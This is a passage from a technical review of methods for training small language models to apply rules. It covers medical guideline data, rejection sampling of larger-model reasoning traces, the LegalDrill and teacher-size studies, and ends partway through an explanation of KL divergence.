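Training on the full reasoning did not help much with this part of the task. When Staniek and colleagues trained the same combined model to output only the sepsis label, its F1 was 0.277. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning program that does not use language, reached 0.332. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is the 24-hour forecast and not the rules, and I think the figures support this. The traces make it possible to see whether an error came from the forecast or from the scoring.

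### Why the strongest models are missing

The comparison includes no leading commercial models. The largest model was Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024. Staniek and colleagues say that the data rules of PhysioNet, which distributes the records, prohibit a comparison with closed models. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) prohibits users from sharing the data with third parties, including through the online interfaces that companies sell, and strongly recommends models that run on the researcher's own machines.

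The ban is not quite absolute. An earlier PhysioNet notice, *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023), suggested Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service for researchers who wanted to use GPT models, provided they opted out of human review of the data. MedGuideX, covered next, reports results for GPT-5.0 on cases from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the database.

A leading model would probably do far better than Llama 70B did. In the intake-interview tests described earlier, a reasoning model with the rules in its prompt got almost every case right when there were at most 48 questions, and SOFA has only six organ scores. The study therefore doesn't show whether a tuned 8-billion-parameter model is better at scoring than the best available alternative. For a hospital that isn't allowed to send its records elsewhere, though, the comparison with open models is the relevant one.

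### Having a larger model write the rules down

SOFA and SAPS-II were already formulas, but most rules are prose, and someone has to translate them into a form a computer can run. In *Can LLMs Reason with Rules?*, an early attempt to do this at scale, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 draft everyday rules in a logical notation, such as the rule that a person who is allergic to a substance can't eat a food that contains it. Three paid checkers reviewed each rule, and the researchers kept only those that all three approved. They then chained these rules into longer ones by replacing a condition with the conditions that imply it. The result, ULogic, has 14,647 rules, of which 6,680 are chains.

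Wang and colleagues did not check the chains separately, reasoning that combining correct rules gives a correct rule. That holds in strict logic, but everyday rules have unstated exceptions, and a chain of three rules has the exceptions of all three. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on most of the collection. On a three-point scale, the student's conclusions scored 2.44 for accuracy, against 2.53 for GPT-4 and 2.38 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also did the scoring. The student learned to write rules, which is different from applying a given rule to a case, and the models it was compared with are long out of date.

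*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turned written medical guidelines into code. It started from an open collection of 37,970 guideline documents, many of them noisy or duplicated, and kept 841 from American sources. GPT-5.4 extracted each recommendation, drafted it as a decision tree, and checked the trees for problems such as branches that led nowhere. An ordinary program then converted the trees into Python functions.

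| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Guidelines kept | 841 |
| Candidate recommendations | 4,750 |
| Usable recommendations | 3,796 |
| Decision trees that passed the checks | 2,800 |
| Working functions | 2,793 |
| Factual questions | 4,963 |
| Counterfactual questions | 5,028 |

GPT-5.4 therefore interprets each guideline, and the code applies that interpretation to individual patients. GPT-5.4 also writes the reasoning traces, but it works from the function, the patient's details and the result, so it describes steps the code has already run.

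A factual question gives the patient's details and asks what the guideline recommends. Shen and colleagues sampled patients so that every condition in each tree was used, and limited the number of cases where the answer was that no action was needed.

### Counterfactual questions

A counterfactual question asks how the answer would change if one fact were different. Shen and colleagues hide one fact about the case, tell the student what the guideline recommended, and then change another fact. The student has to infer the hidden fact from the original recommendation, apply the change and work out the new recommendation. This is meant to teach the student which facts the decision depends on.

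One of their functions requires an intensive care unit to act when its number of patients reaches three times its usual capacity. Suppose the capacity is hidden, and the question is whether 36 patients require action, given that 30 did not. If the usual capacity is 12, the threshold is 36 and the unit must act. If it is 13, the threshold is 39 and the unit need not. Both capacities are consistent with no action at 30 patients, so the question has no single right answer, although the training data gives one.

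Shen and colleagues found this problem in their own audit. The hidden fact is a yes or a no in 4,623 of the counterfactual questions, and in 1,123 of these both values fit what the student is told. Both values also lead to the same final answer, so the kind of problem seen in the intensive-care example is probably confined to the other 405 questions. The researchers do not know how many of those are affected.

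The audit also found a rule that the code gets wrong. Under a guideline on urine samples from children, staff should use a catheter if they can't get a reliable sample in the ordinary way. The function could recommend both methods because it did not let the exception override the general rule. Correcting the function changes the stored results for four of its six counterfactual questions. Rerunning the code had reproduced every stored answer in the data set, including this function's, because a wrong function gives the same wrong answer each time. Shen and colleagues found the error by comparing one function with its source, so there is no estimate of how many of the 2,793 functions have similar faults. I would want an expert to review at least a random sample before training on data like this.

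### What the guideline data achieved

Shen and colleagues trained two students, from Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, first on a mixture of the two question types and then by reinforcement learning on the factual questions. They tested both students on four sets of medical cases from other sources: published case reports (MedCaseReasoning), licensing-exam questions (MedQA), patients with one of four abdominal conditions (MIMIC-CDM-FI) and emergency-department visits (ER-Reason). The tests mostly require a diagnosis, so they measure whether practice with guidelines carries over to broader medical reasoning. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

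| Test | Qwen3.5-4B | MedGuideX-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | MedGuideX-9B | GPT-5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCaseReasoning | 28.65 | 35.34 | 32.66 | 41.36 | 54.96 |
| MedQA | 72.43 | 77.06 | 73.21 | 80.13 | 87.43 |
| MIMIC-CDM-FI | 80.40 | 82.40 | 81.60 | 85.20 | 85.10 |
| ER-Reason | 23.60 | 25.90 | 25.70 | 28.70 | 33.70 |
| Average | 51.27 | 55.18 | 53.29 | 58.85 | 65.30 |

The tuned 4-billion-parameter model beat the untuned 9-billion-parameter one on all four tests, so training improved the smaller model more than switching to one over twice its size would have. Tuning the 9-billion-parameter model cut its gap to GPT-5.0 from 12.0 points to 6.5. The tuned model matched GPT-5.0 on the abdominal cases, which have only four possible diagnoses, but stayed well behind on the case reports.

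OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.0 several times. Shen and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.4 to build the training data and GPT-6.1 Sol to write test cases, but included neither in the comparison. Some of the other large models also did suspiciously badly. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 48% on the exam questions, worse than eight of the eleven open medical models tested, all of which have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Perhaps something in the set-up, such as a limit on answer length, lowered its score.

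Training also caused the students to miss some questions they had previously answered correctly. On the case reports, the 9-billion-parameter model corrected 133 earlier mistakes and made 55 new ones.

To measure how much the code contributed, Shen and colleagues trained a second student on the same questions, with answers and reasoning that GPT-5.4 wrote directly from the guideline text. This is the study's most informative comparison because it tests a program against a larger model as the source of the answers. On the case reports, the student taught by GPT-5.4 gained 6.5 points over the untuned model, and the student taught by the code gained 8.7. On the exam questions, the gains were 5.6 and 6.9. The student taught by the code did better under all 15 training schedules they tried, so its advantage looks real, but the student taught by GPT-5.4 achieved about three-quarters or more of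 the same improvement.

Simpler ways of using the guidelines did much worse. Looking up relevant passages and adding them to the prompt raised the 9-billion-parameter model's average by 0.8 points. Training it on the raw guideline text lowered the average by 4.8 points, perhaps because learning to reproduce a guideline gives no practice in applying it.

### Guidelines the student had not seen

The test closest to rule-following used guidelines that Shen and colleagues had kept out of training. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 100 patient cases and two altered versions of each, one with a change that should affect the recommendation and one with a change that should not. The models received the relevant guideline passage with every case.

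| Model | All 300 versions | Versions where the answer should change | Original and changed version both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.7% | 49% | 35% |
| Taught by GPT-5.4 directly | 64.3% | 54% | 41% |
| MedGuideX-9B | 68.3% | 61% | 51% |

The last column is the hardest test, because a model that ignores the altered fact will get one of the two versions wrong. MedGuideX-9B also improved where the recommendation should stay the same, from 61% to 70%. This is reassuring because Shen and colleagues had discarded every counterfactual question in which the change made no difference, which could have trained the model to treat every change as important.

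The lead over the student taught by GPT-5.4 is 12 answers out of 300, which could easily be partly luck because the versions come in related groups of three. GPT-6.1 Sol also supplied the reference answers, so the scores measure agreement with a larger model, not with doctors. The student was still wrong almost a third of the time when given the rule. It gave a sound reason even less often than it gave a correct answer, as the section on checking reasoning discusses.

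Two physicians also compared the reasoning of MedGuideX-9B and GPT-5.0 on 30 cases and mostly preferred MedGuideX-9B's, especially for completeness. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had picked the cases partly for the quality of MedGuideX's explanations.

### Reading the facts

The data in both main studies is tidier than what an organisation receives. Staniek and colleagues gave their student model labelled measurements, and Shen and colleagues generated patients from the variables in their functions. *CMQCIC-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses Chinese patient notes, with 785 cases and 76 hospital quality indicators. The task is to decide whether a patient counts towards an indicator, such as the share of brain-haemorrhage patients who are no worse at discharge than at admission. GPT-4o broke each indicator into facts to look up and a logical rule to apply to them, and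 human experts reviewed the result.

Most mistakes came from misreading or missing facts in the notes. With the rules broken down in this way and no worked example, these mistakes made 23% of answers wrong, averaged over 20 models, while misapplying the rule made 7% wrong. For instance, a model might not realise that a score on a particular questionnaire means that staff had screened the patient for depression.

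Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the benchmark and tested it on 314 private hospital records. Its score rose by 6.7 to 14.3 points, depending on the prompt style, and it did about as well as the untuned 7-billion-parameter version or better. The test was small, but it suggests that a student model can learn to read records and apply rules together from fewer than 800 examples.

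A program can apply the rules to any set of facts and record the correct reasoning steps, but it can't write realistic source documents, such as a rambling discharge note. Developers have to collect real documents or use a larger model to generate realistic ones.

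## Collecting worked reasoning from a larger model

Many rules can't be written as a program because applying them depends on what words mean in context. Examples include deciding whether a power of attorney lets the agent trade securities and whether a privacy policy allows a certain use of data. For such rules, the teacher is usually a larger language model, which writes out its reasoning as it applies the rule to a case. That reasoning may be wrong, so the quality of the training data depends on how the trainer checks it.

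### Drawing and filtering traces

The trainer writes a prompt that contains the rules and one case, and asks for the reasoning and then the answer. The trainer draws several traces this way and applies rejection sampling, discarding those whose final answer differs from the known one. If x is a case with known answer y, and the teacher returns a trace r and an answer ŷ, the training set is

{(x, r, ŷ) : ŷ = y}

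The known answers usually come from past decisions or expert labels. The trainer also needs a teacher model whose reasoning is visible, and several companies hide their models' reasoning, as a later section discusses.

A good teacher model reaches the correct answer on most questions. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) ran Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 397 billion parameters, on about 311,000 exam-style questions and let it retry the ones it got wrong. They ended up with 283,335 correct traces, or 91%. The yield was lower on a set of graduate-level science questions, where the model produced a usable trace for only 135 of 198. Keeping only traces with correct answers therefore skews the training data towards easy cases, and in a rulebook the hard cases are often the ones with exceptions.

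### A wrong reading with the right answer

The 45-year-old woman who withdraws $15,000 owes no additional tax because one exception covers the $10,000 she spends on her first home and another covers the $5,000 she spends on tuition. A teacher model might instead write that she owes nothing because withdrawals by first-time buyers are exempt. This reasoning ignores the $10,000 limit and the tuition spending, but the answer is correct, so the filter, which checks only the final answer, keeps the trace.

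| Withdrawal | Correct additional tax | Tax under the misreading |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000, all on a first home | $0 | $0 |
| $15,000: $10,000 on a first home, $5,000 on tuition | $0 | $0 |
| $15,000: $10,000 on a first home, $5,000 on a car | $500 | $0 |
| $25,000, all on a first home | $1,500 | $0 |

Only the last two cases expose the mistake. If the training set has no cases like them, every trace with this misreading passes the filter. A trainer who can guess the likely misreadings can make the filter much stricter by adding cases where those misreadings change the answer.

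How much gets through depends on how easily a flawed trace can land on the right answer. Let q be the share of the teacher's traces that reason soundly, and g the chance that a flawed trace still ends correctly. Assuming that sound traces always end correctly, the share of flawed traces among those the filter keeps is

(1 − q)g / (q + (1 − q)g)

If the teacher reasons soundly 80% of the time and the answer is a dollar amount, g, the chance that flawed reasoning still reaches the right answer, might be 5%, and about 1% of the kept traces would be flawed. If the answer is yes or no, g is closer to 50%, and about 11% of the kept traces would be flawed.

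Retries bring more hard cases into the training set, but for yes/no questions they also bring in many flawed traces. If the teacher reads a difficult yes/no case correctly only one time in ten, a single draw passes the filter 55% of the time, and 82% of the traces that pass are flawed. With up to four draws, the case enters the training set 96% of the time, and its trace still has an 82% chance of being flawed.

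Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) roughly measured the problem in *LegalDrill* by having a judge model, Qwen3-8B, look for legal errors in the reasoning behind each answer. On 276 yes/no questions about whether a simplified section of tax law applies to a set of facts, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 83% correctly, but the judge accepted only 62% of its responses. So the judge faulted the reasoning behind about a quarter of its correct answers, and a filter that checked only answers would have kept all of them. For Qwen3-30B the share was about 41%. The judge is smaller than either model and probably missed some errors and faulted some sound reasoning, but the figure for GPT-4o is close to the 27.6% that Ho and colleagues found on date questions.

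### What poor traces do to the student

Traces that all reach the correct answer can still differ greatly in value. In *Efficient Post-Training for Industry-Specialized Reasoning in Small Language Models*, a study from Amazon Web Services, Cai, Liu and colleagues tested this on FinQA, a set of questions about company financial reports. One question gives an airline's fuel bill as $9,896 million, or 23.6% of its operating expenses, and asks for total operating expenses, which are about $41,932 million.

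The student was Qwen3-4B, which could already reason step by step. For each of 6,251 training questions, Cai and colleagues collected ten reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and ten from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from it. They kept only the traces whose answers Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked as correct. They also had DeepSeek-R1 summarise its own traces.

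| Training data | Examples | Accuracy on FinQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.05% |
| Answers without reasoning | 6,251 | 72.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1's correct traces | 46,647 | 74.98% |
| The shorter half of those traces | 23,300 | 73.32% |
| The same traces, summarised | 46,647 | 72.62% |
| The 1.5-billion-parameter model's correct traces | 23,678 | 60.16% |

Training on the weak teacher's traces lowered the student's score by almost 11 points, although every trace had passed the check. The student improved when trained on the shorter half of DeepSeek-R1's traces, which was about the same size, so the amount of data doesn't explain the drop. Cai and colleagues attribute it to the quality of the reasoning, but the weak teacher's correct answers probably also came mostly from the easier questions. All the answers in both training sets were correct, so a trainer couldn't have predicted the difference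 from the share of correct answers.

### Training on the student's own mistakes

LegalDrill, by researchers at Purdue University and Fidelity Investments, starts from the errors the student model makes. The students were Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the teacher was either GPT-4o or Qwen3-30B.

First, the student answers a set of legal questions and explains its reasoning. The teacher compares each response with the correct answer, names the type of error, such as a missed condition, and writes an instruction for making the same error in any other text. One such instruction is to ignore the time frame when calculating a limitation period. The instructions mention no particular contract, so the trainer can combine each one with many cases.

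For each combination, the teacher writes a flawed trace that follows the instruction to the wrong answer, and then a sound trace that corrects it. The student then judges both, and the trainer reads off the probabilities it gives to the words "correct" and "incorrect":

s = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(incorrect))

difficulty = s(flawed trace) − s(sound trace)

If the student gives the flawed trace 0.7 and the sound one 0.4, the difficulty is 0.3 and the pair is useful. If it gives them 0.2 and 0.9, it already ranks the sound trace higher, so the trainer drops the pair. The student first trains on the sound traces in the ordinary way, then on the pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. About 1,000 to 2,000 examples were enough, and most of the gain came in the first two rounds.

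The table gives results for the 1.7-billion-parameter student with Qwen3-30B as its teacher. The first figure is the share of correct answers, and the bracketed figure is the share of responses whose reasoning the judge also accepted.

| Test | Student before training | Student after training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer contracts | 79% (70%) | 96% (89%) | 98% (92%) |
| Contract clauses | 87% (81%) | 93% (83%) | 96% (93%) |
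| Tax statutes | 66% (37%) | 73% (42%) | 86% (51%) |
| Privacy policies | 47% (30%) | 85% (59%) | 83% (65%) |

The student came close to its teacher on contracts and privacy policies. It remained furthest behind on the tax questions, which come closest to rule-based reasoning, scoring 73% to the teacher's 86%. Its F1 score on these questions rose only from 0.38 to 0.39, while GPT-4o scored 0.81, so the student may mostly be giving the more common answer.

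On Fidelity's own documents, the student taught by GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, with 92% against 91% on powers of attorney and 90% against 89% on trusts. Each test asks the same questions about every document, 13 for powers of attorney and 12 for trusts, which suits a small specialised model.

The method targets the student's errors but does little to catch the teacher's. The flawed traces always end in the wrong answer, so the student never trains against a trace that misreads the rule but reaches the right answer. The teacher also has the right answer when it writes the sound trace, and nobody checks its steps. The difficulty score could even favour bad pairs, because a student that rightly rates a faulty "sound" trace poorly produces a high score.

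An example in the LegalDrill appendix suggests that this happens. The question is whether a privacy policy lets advertising networks and other third parties collect the network address of the user's device. The passage the student quotes lists such an address among the data the app collects, and refers to another section for examples. The untrained student answered no because the passage does not mention third parties, but the labelled answer is yes. In the sound trace, the teacher claims that the clause allows collection by third parties, although the quoted passage does not. After training, the student answers yes and reasons that automatic collection "often involves third-party services". Li and colleagues present this as a corrected error, but the student's original objection looks at least as good as the reasoning that replaced it.

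Cai and colleagues also found, using a simpler method, that a student's own mistakes make good training data. They sampled their trained student 20 times on each FinQA question, paired its correct attempts with its wrong ones, and ran DPO on 19,450 such pairs. Accuracy rose from 74.98% to 78.64%, above DeepSeek-R1 (71.84%) and the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-120b (75.59%), neither of which had been trained on FinQA. Pairing DeepSeek-R1's correct traces with the small model's wrong ones instead lowered accuracy to 69.66%. The student may have learned to distinguish the two models' styles rather than good reasoning from bad. The self-generated pairs are still sorted only by final answer, so a trace that misreads the question but reaches the right answer counts as correct.

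### A rulebook for the teacher only

A teacher model reasons better about a rule when the rule is in its prompt, and a student trained on the teacher's reasoning traces may not need to be given the rule. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, using a short plain-English rulebook that they call a standard operating procedure.

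There was no official rulebook, so language models wrote one from labelled documents. One model applies the current rules to a batch of cases. A second model proposes exceptions for rules that gave a wrong result and new rules for cases that no rule covered. A search then picks up to eight rules that work best together on a separate set of cases. One rule, for hospital discharge notes, predicts that a cancer patient will return to hospital soon if the disease is unstable or under intensive treatment. Its exception covers stable patients who have started no cancer treatment and have no new complications.

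Zhou and colleagues gave the teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, the rulebook with each document and up to four attempts at the correct label. They kept the first reasoning trace that reached it. Depending on the task, the teacher failed all four attempts on 11% to 21% of the documents, and they excluded those documents from this stage. They trained the student, Qwen3-4B, on the documents, traces and labels, but never gave it the rulebook.

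In one test case, a patient had spots on the liver that might be cancer and went home in stable condition to wait for biopsy results. GPT-4.1 mini without the rulebook predicted a return to hospital. The student, after a further stage of reinforcement learning, correctly predicted no return, reasoning that no treatment was under way. It applied the rule's exception without having the text of the rule to consult.

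The three tasks were to decide whether a confidentiality agreement supports a statement, whether a conference accepted a paper, based on its reviews, and whether a patient returned to hospital. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label.

| Method | Contracts | Paper reviews | Hospital returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher without the rulebook | 0.743 | 0.789 | 0.517 |
| Teacher with the rulebook | 0.790 | 0.795 | 0.597 |
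| Student, traces written without the rulebook | 0.798 | 0.803 | 0.567 |
| Student, traces written with the rulebook | 0.817 | 0.821 | 0.620 |
| Student trained on labels alone | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.630 |

Giving the teacher the rulebook improved the student by about 2 points on the first two tasks and 5 on the third. The student also beat its teacher, but it had information the teacher lacked. Zhou and colleagues kept only traces with the correct label, which in effect gave the student thousands of labels, whereas the rulebook came from a few hundred documents.

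The last row counts against the method, since a student trained only to output labels was more accurate on all three tasks than the one trained on traces. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on traces matched or beat the label-only student. In this experiment, the main benefit of the traces was therefore that the student could explain its decisions.

The prompt required the teacher to use the rules without naming them. That makes sense for a student with no rulebook, but a reader then can't match a decision to a particular rule. For a statute or a content policy, it would be better for the teacher to name the provision it applies so that a reviewer can look it up.

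### Which teacher, and how long a trace

Researchers disagree about whether the strongest teacher is the best one for a small student. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) argued in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that it often isn't. They trained ten students, of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on solutions to 7,500 competition-style maths problems and averaged their scores on five maths tests. They compared two pairs of teachers. The first pair was QwQ-32B-Preview, which wrote long traces full of second thoughts, and Qwen2.5-32B, which wrote short ones. The second was two Qwen2.5 models, with 72 and 3 billion parameters.

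Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better after training on short traces, and larger students did better after training on long ones. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 34.2 with short traces and 27.0 with long ones, while the 32-billion-parameter student averaged 59.3 and 73.0. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in maths showed a smaller gap, so they suspect that small models know too little about the subject to follow elaborate reasoning.

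Their remedy, Mix Distillation, combines one part long traces with four parts short ones. A 3-billion-parameter student averaged 45.9 across five tests after training on this mixture, compared with 43.4 for short traces and 40.3 for long ones. Part of the 3.1-point gap between short and long traces is noise, because 1.3 points of it come from two questions on a test with only 30. But the student also did worse with long traces on the largest test, where it solved 56.2% of 5,000 problems, compared with 61.0% with short traces.

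Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, reran these experiments with the same data and code and added the students' scores before training. Training had made the student worse in most configurations. The original comparison was therefore mostly between students that training had made worse by different amounts, and the right choice for those maths tasks would have been not to train the student.

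Kajitsuka and colleagues also found a likely reason for Mix Distillation's advantage. Its training run used larger batches, so it updated the student's parameters only a tenth as many times as the runs it was compared with. When they gave plain training on the large teacher's traces the same batch size, it matched or beat the mixture. They tested this only on a 7-billion-parameter student, so the result may not hold for the 3-billion-parameter students in the original paper.

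Kajitsuka and colleagues then looked for tasks where training should help. They chose 15 tasks from BigBench Hard on which the teachers, prompted with a few examples, beat the students by more than 30 points on average. The tasks include sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, and classifying translation errors. They also kept every case each teacher solved, whereas Li and colleagues had kept only the problems that both teachers in a comparison solved. Using only shared problems isolates the quality of the reasoning but removes a strong teacher's advantage of solving more problems.

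The table compares the two studies' results for the Qwen students. Each figure is the gain, in points, from using the longer traces or the larger teacher. The figures for Kajitsuka and colleagues are averages over all 15 tasks, and their smaller teacher had 14 billion parameters, not 3 billion.

| Student size | Longer traces: Li and colleagues | Longer traces: Kajitsuka and colleagues | Larger teacher: Li and colleagues | Larger teacher: Kajitsuka and colleagues |
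|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −4.7 | +2.2 | −3.5 | −4.4 |
| 1.5 billion | −7.1 | +0.8 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 3 billion | −3.1 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +2.2 |
| 7 billion | +1.7 | −0.5 | +6.6 | +1.7 |

The studies agree more about the teacher's size than the dispute suggests. In both, the smallest student learned better from the smaller teacher, and students of 3 billion parameters or more did at least as well with the larger one. Kajitsuka and colleagues fairly conclude that the gap does not consistently dominate, but they still saw signs of it in eight of the eleven tasks where training helped. The two studies do conflict on trace length. The penalty for long traces was large in the maths experiments but almost vanished on tasks where the student had something to gain.

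A strong teacher's advantage came mostly from the number of cases it could solve. On a task that asks for the missing closing brackets in a sequence, the 72-billion-parameter teacher produced 90 usable traces and the 14-billion-parameter teacher produced 49. A 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 49% when trained on the larger teacher's traces and 14% when trained on the smaller teacher's. When Kajitsuka and colleagues kept only the cases that both teachers had solved, the two students scored 12% each. If the weaker teacher can't solve cases involving a rulebook's exceptions, its student will see few examples of them, which is a good reason to use the stronger teacher.

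### Shortening long traces

Griot and colleagues studied the effect of length by having two mid-sized models rewrite long traces from Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120b at 9% to 21% of their original length. They trained students of 0.8 to 20 billion parameters on the originals and the rewrites, and tested them on a mixture of maths, science, medicine and common-sense questions. The original traces gave the highest overall accuracy in every configuration. The table covers the small students, which they trained with LoRA, and the better of the two rewriting models.

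| Student | Qwen3.5 traces, original | Qwen3.5 traces, rewritten | gpt-oss traces, original | gpt-oss traces, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 52.8% | 50.6% | 56.9% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 65.7% | 62.0% | 70.4% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 86.2% | 83.0% | 86.6% | 82.9% |

Rewriting cut training time by a factor of 2 to 7.6. The students also wrote answers that were 3 to 19 times shorter, which matters for an organisation that processes many cases. Accuracy fell most in medicine, by 5 to 9 points for the larger students. Griot and colleagues suggest that medical traces contain many facts, such as doses and contraindications, so little of the text is padding. Traces about statutes are probably similar, since dropping one condition can change the result.

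The one exception was on maths, where the 8-billion-parameter Llama student did better with rewritten traces. This was because, after training on Qwen3.5's original traces, it often reached the 8,192-token limit before giving an answer.

Several differences in set-up could explain why these results conflict. The students that Li and colleagues used had already gone through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions, and were good at maths before training began. More training moved them away from a good starting point, and longer traces may have moved them further. Kajitsuka and colleagues found some support for this, since runs with fewer parameter updates did less damage. Griot and colleagues mostly used base models without this tuning, which have less existing skill to lose and more to learn, and gave them more than 50 times as many traces.

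The studies also obtained short traces in different ways. Li and colleagues used traces that a teacher had written concisely from the start. Griot and colleagues cut down long traces afterwards and, like Cai and colleagues, found that the shortened versions were worse than the originals. Comparing the two teachers in the Griot study is a more direct test. The traces from gpt-oss-120b were about half as long as Qwen3.5's, and it solved almost as many questions. Its original traces produced better students than Qwen3.5's in six of seven configurations and tied in the seventh, with the largest gains for the weaker students. A teacher that reasons briefly by itself may therefore be better than a long-winded one. Shortening a long trace seems to lose something the student needs, though nobody has tested either idea on a rulebook.

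Before choosing a teacher, a trainer should measure what the untrained student can do. Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest prompting the student and the teacher with a few worked examples, and training only if the teacher leads by around 30 points. On an object-counting task just below that threshold, training lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 82% to between 40% and 56%, depending on the teacher.

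### Whether the trace adds anything

All of this assumes that the student learns something from the trace that it could not learn from the final output. Elaraby, Elhady and Litman tested this assumption on summaries of Canadian court opinions in *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (August 2026). They scored each summary by the share of the case's important arguments it covered, using 1,049 expert-annotated opinions. The students were Qwen3 models trained on up to 1,000 other opinions.

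The teacher was Qwen3-14B. One group of students trained on its summaries, another on its reasoning traces, and a third on both. For each student, the table gives the better of two scores, one with reasoning before writing and one without.

| Training data | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.530 | 0.635 | 0.658 |
| Summaries by experts | 0.600 | 0.618 | 0.613 | 0.526 |
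| Teacher's summaries | 0.628 | 0.723 | 0.744 | 0.784 |
| Teacher's traces | 0.632 | 0.718 | 0.745 | 0.779 |
| Both | 0.632 | 0.733 | 0.753 | 0.785 |

Adding the traces to the summaries raised the score by 0.01 or less. Ten training documents produced most of the improvement, so the students were probably learning what kind of content to include, which a few examples can show. They learned this better from the teacher's summaries than from the experts' summaries, which made the largest student worse.

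Elaraby and colleagues also tried GPT-5 mini as a teacher, using only its summaries because OpenAI does not release its reasoning. GPT-5 mini scored 0.742 on the task itself, almost the same as Qwen3-14B's 0.738, but its students did worse at every size. The 8-billion-parameter student reached 0.741 with GPT-5 mini and 0.784 with Qwen3-14B. The researchers think a Qwen student may learn more easily from text written by a model of the same family. A teacher's own score is an unreliable guide to how well it teaches, so it makes sense to train on small samples from two or three teachers before paying for a full set.

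A 250-word summary already shows which arguments the teacher selected, so the trace adds little. A yes/no verdict on a tax question shows almost none of the teacher's reasoning, so the trace could matter much more. The evidence from tasks with short answers is mixed. On FinQA, training on correct traces from a strong teacher beat training on bare answers by 2.3 points. In the Griot study, the 9-billion-parameter student scored 86.2% with traces and 78.1% with answers alone, and some of the other students trained on bare answers failed completely, generating text until they hit the limit. However, the classifier that Zhou and colleagues trained on labels alone was more accurate than their student trained with traces. The classifier had a fixed set of two or three labels and thousands of examples of each task. Under those conditions, a trainer who cares only about accuracy may not need traces.

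## Training the small model

After getting examples from a program or a larger model, the trainer decides how the student should learn from them. This mostly means choosing a loss function, which produces a number that gets smaller as the student gets closer to what the trainer wants. Training changes the student's parameters step by step to lower that number. Trainers commonly use four methods.

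| Method | Source of the training text | Basis of the score | What the trainer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Teacher or program | The student's probability for each word | Cases with finished traces |
| Distilling a prompt | A model with the rules in its prompt | That model's word-by-word probabilities | The rules and some cases |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's word-by-word probabilities | Cases and a teacher that exposes its probabilities |
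| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | The student | An automatic check of the final answer | Cases with answers a program can check |

### Imitating traces

Imitation is ordinary fine-tuning on finished traces. The loss is the cross-entropy:

L = −(1/n) Σ log S(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the case, y₁ to yₙ are the word pieces of the trace, and S is the probability the student gives to the next word piece. A word piece with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30, so training changes the student most where it gave the trace a low probability.

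A few thousand examples can be enough when all the traces follow one pattern. Training on 15,000 examples taught an 8-billion-parameter model to compute organ-failure scores almost perfectly. Open-ended reasoning takes far more examples. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 60% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) after training on traces for 400,000 problems. The company estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million problems, because each gain needed several times more data than the last.

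Imitation typically fails because the student never practises recovering from its own mistakes. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) explains that the student and the teacher write differently, so in use the student reaches partial answers that the teacher rarely or never produces. Suppose the student writes that the 45-year-old woman is over 59½. A careful teacher would not write that, so the training data has no example of correcting it, and the student will probably carry on to a conclusion that fits the false step. This has more chances to happen in a longer trace.

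### Forward and reverse KL divergence

To train a student on the teacher's probabilities, a trainer needs a measure of the mismatch between the two models. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. If T(w) and S(w) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to a possible next step w, then

forward KL = Σ T(w) log(T(w) / S(w))

reverse KL = Σ S(w) log(S(w) / T(w))

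Forward KL is large when the student rarely does something the teacher often does, while reverse KL is large when the student often does something the teacher almost never does. Training by imitation minimizes forward KL, because over many traces sampled from the teacher, the average cross-entropy equals forward KL plus an amount that depends only on the teacher.

For the woman who withdrew $15,000 and spent it on a first home and tuition, the next step in the trace could validly apply either the home exception or the tuition exception. Concluding that first-time buyers never owe the tax would be invalid. Student A nearly always applies the home exception first, while student B does not distinguish among the three steps.

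| Next step | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the home exception | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| Apply the tuition exception | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Conclude that first-time buyers never owe the tax | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
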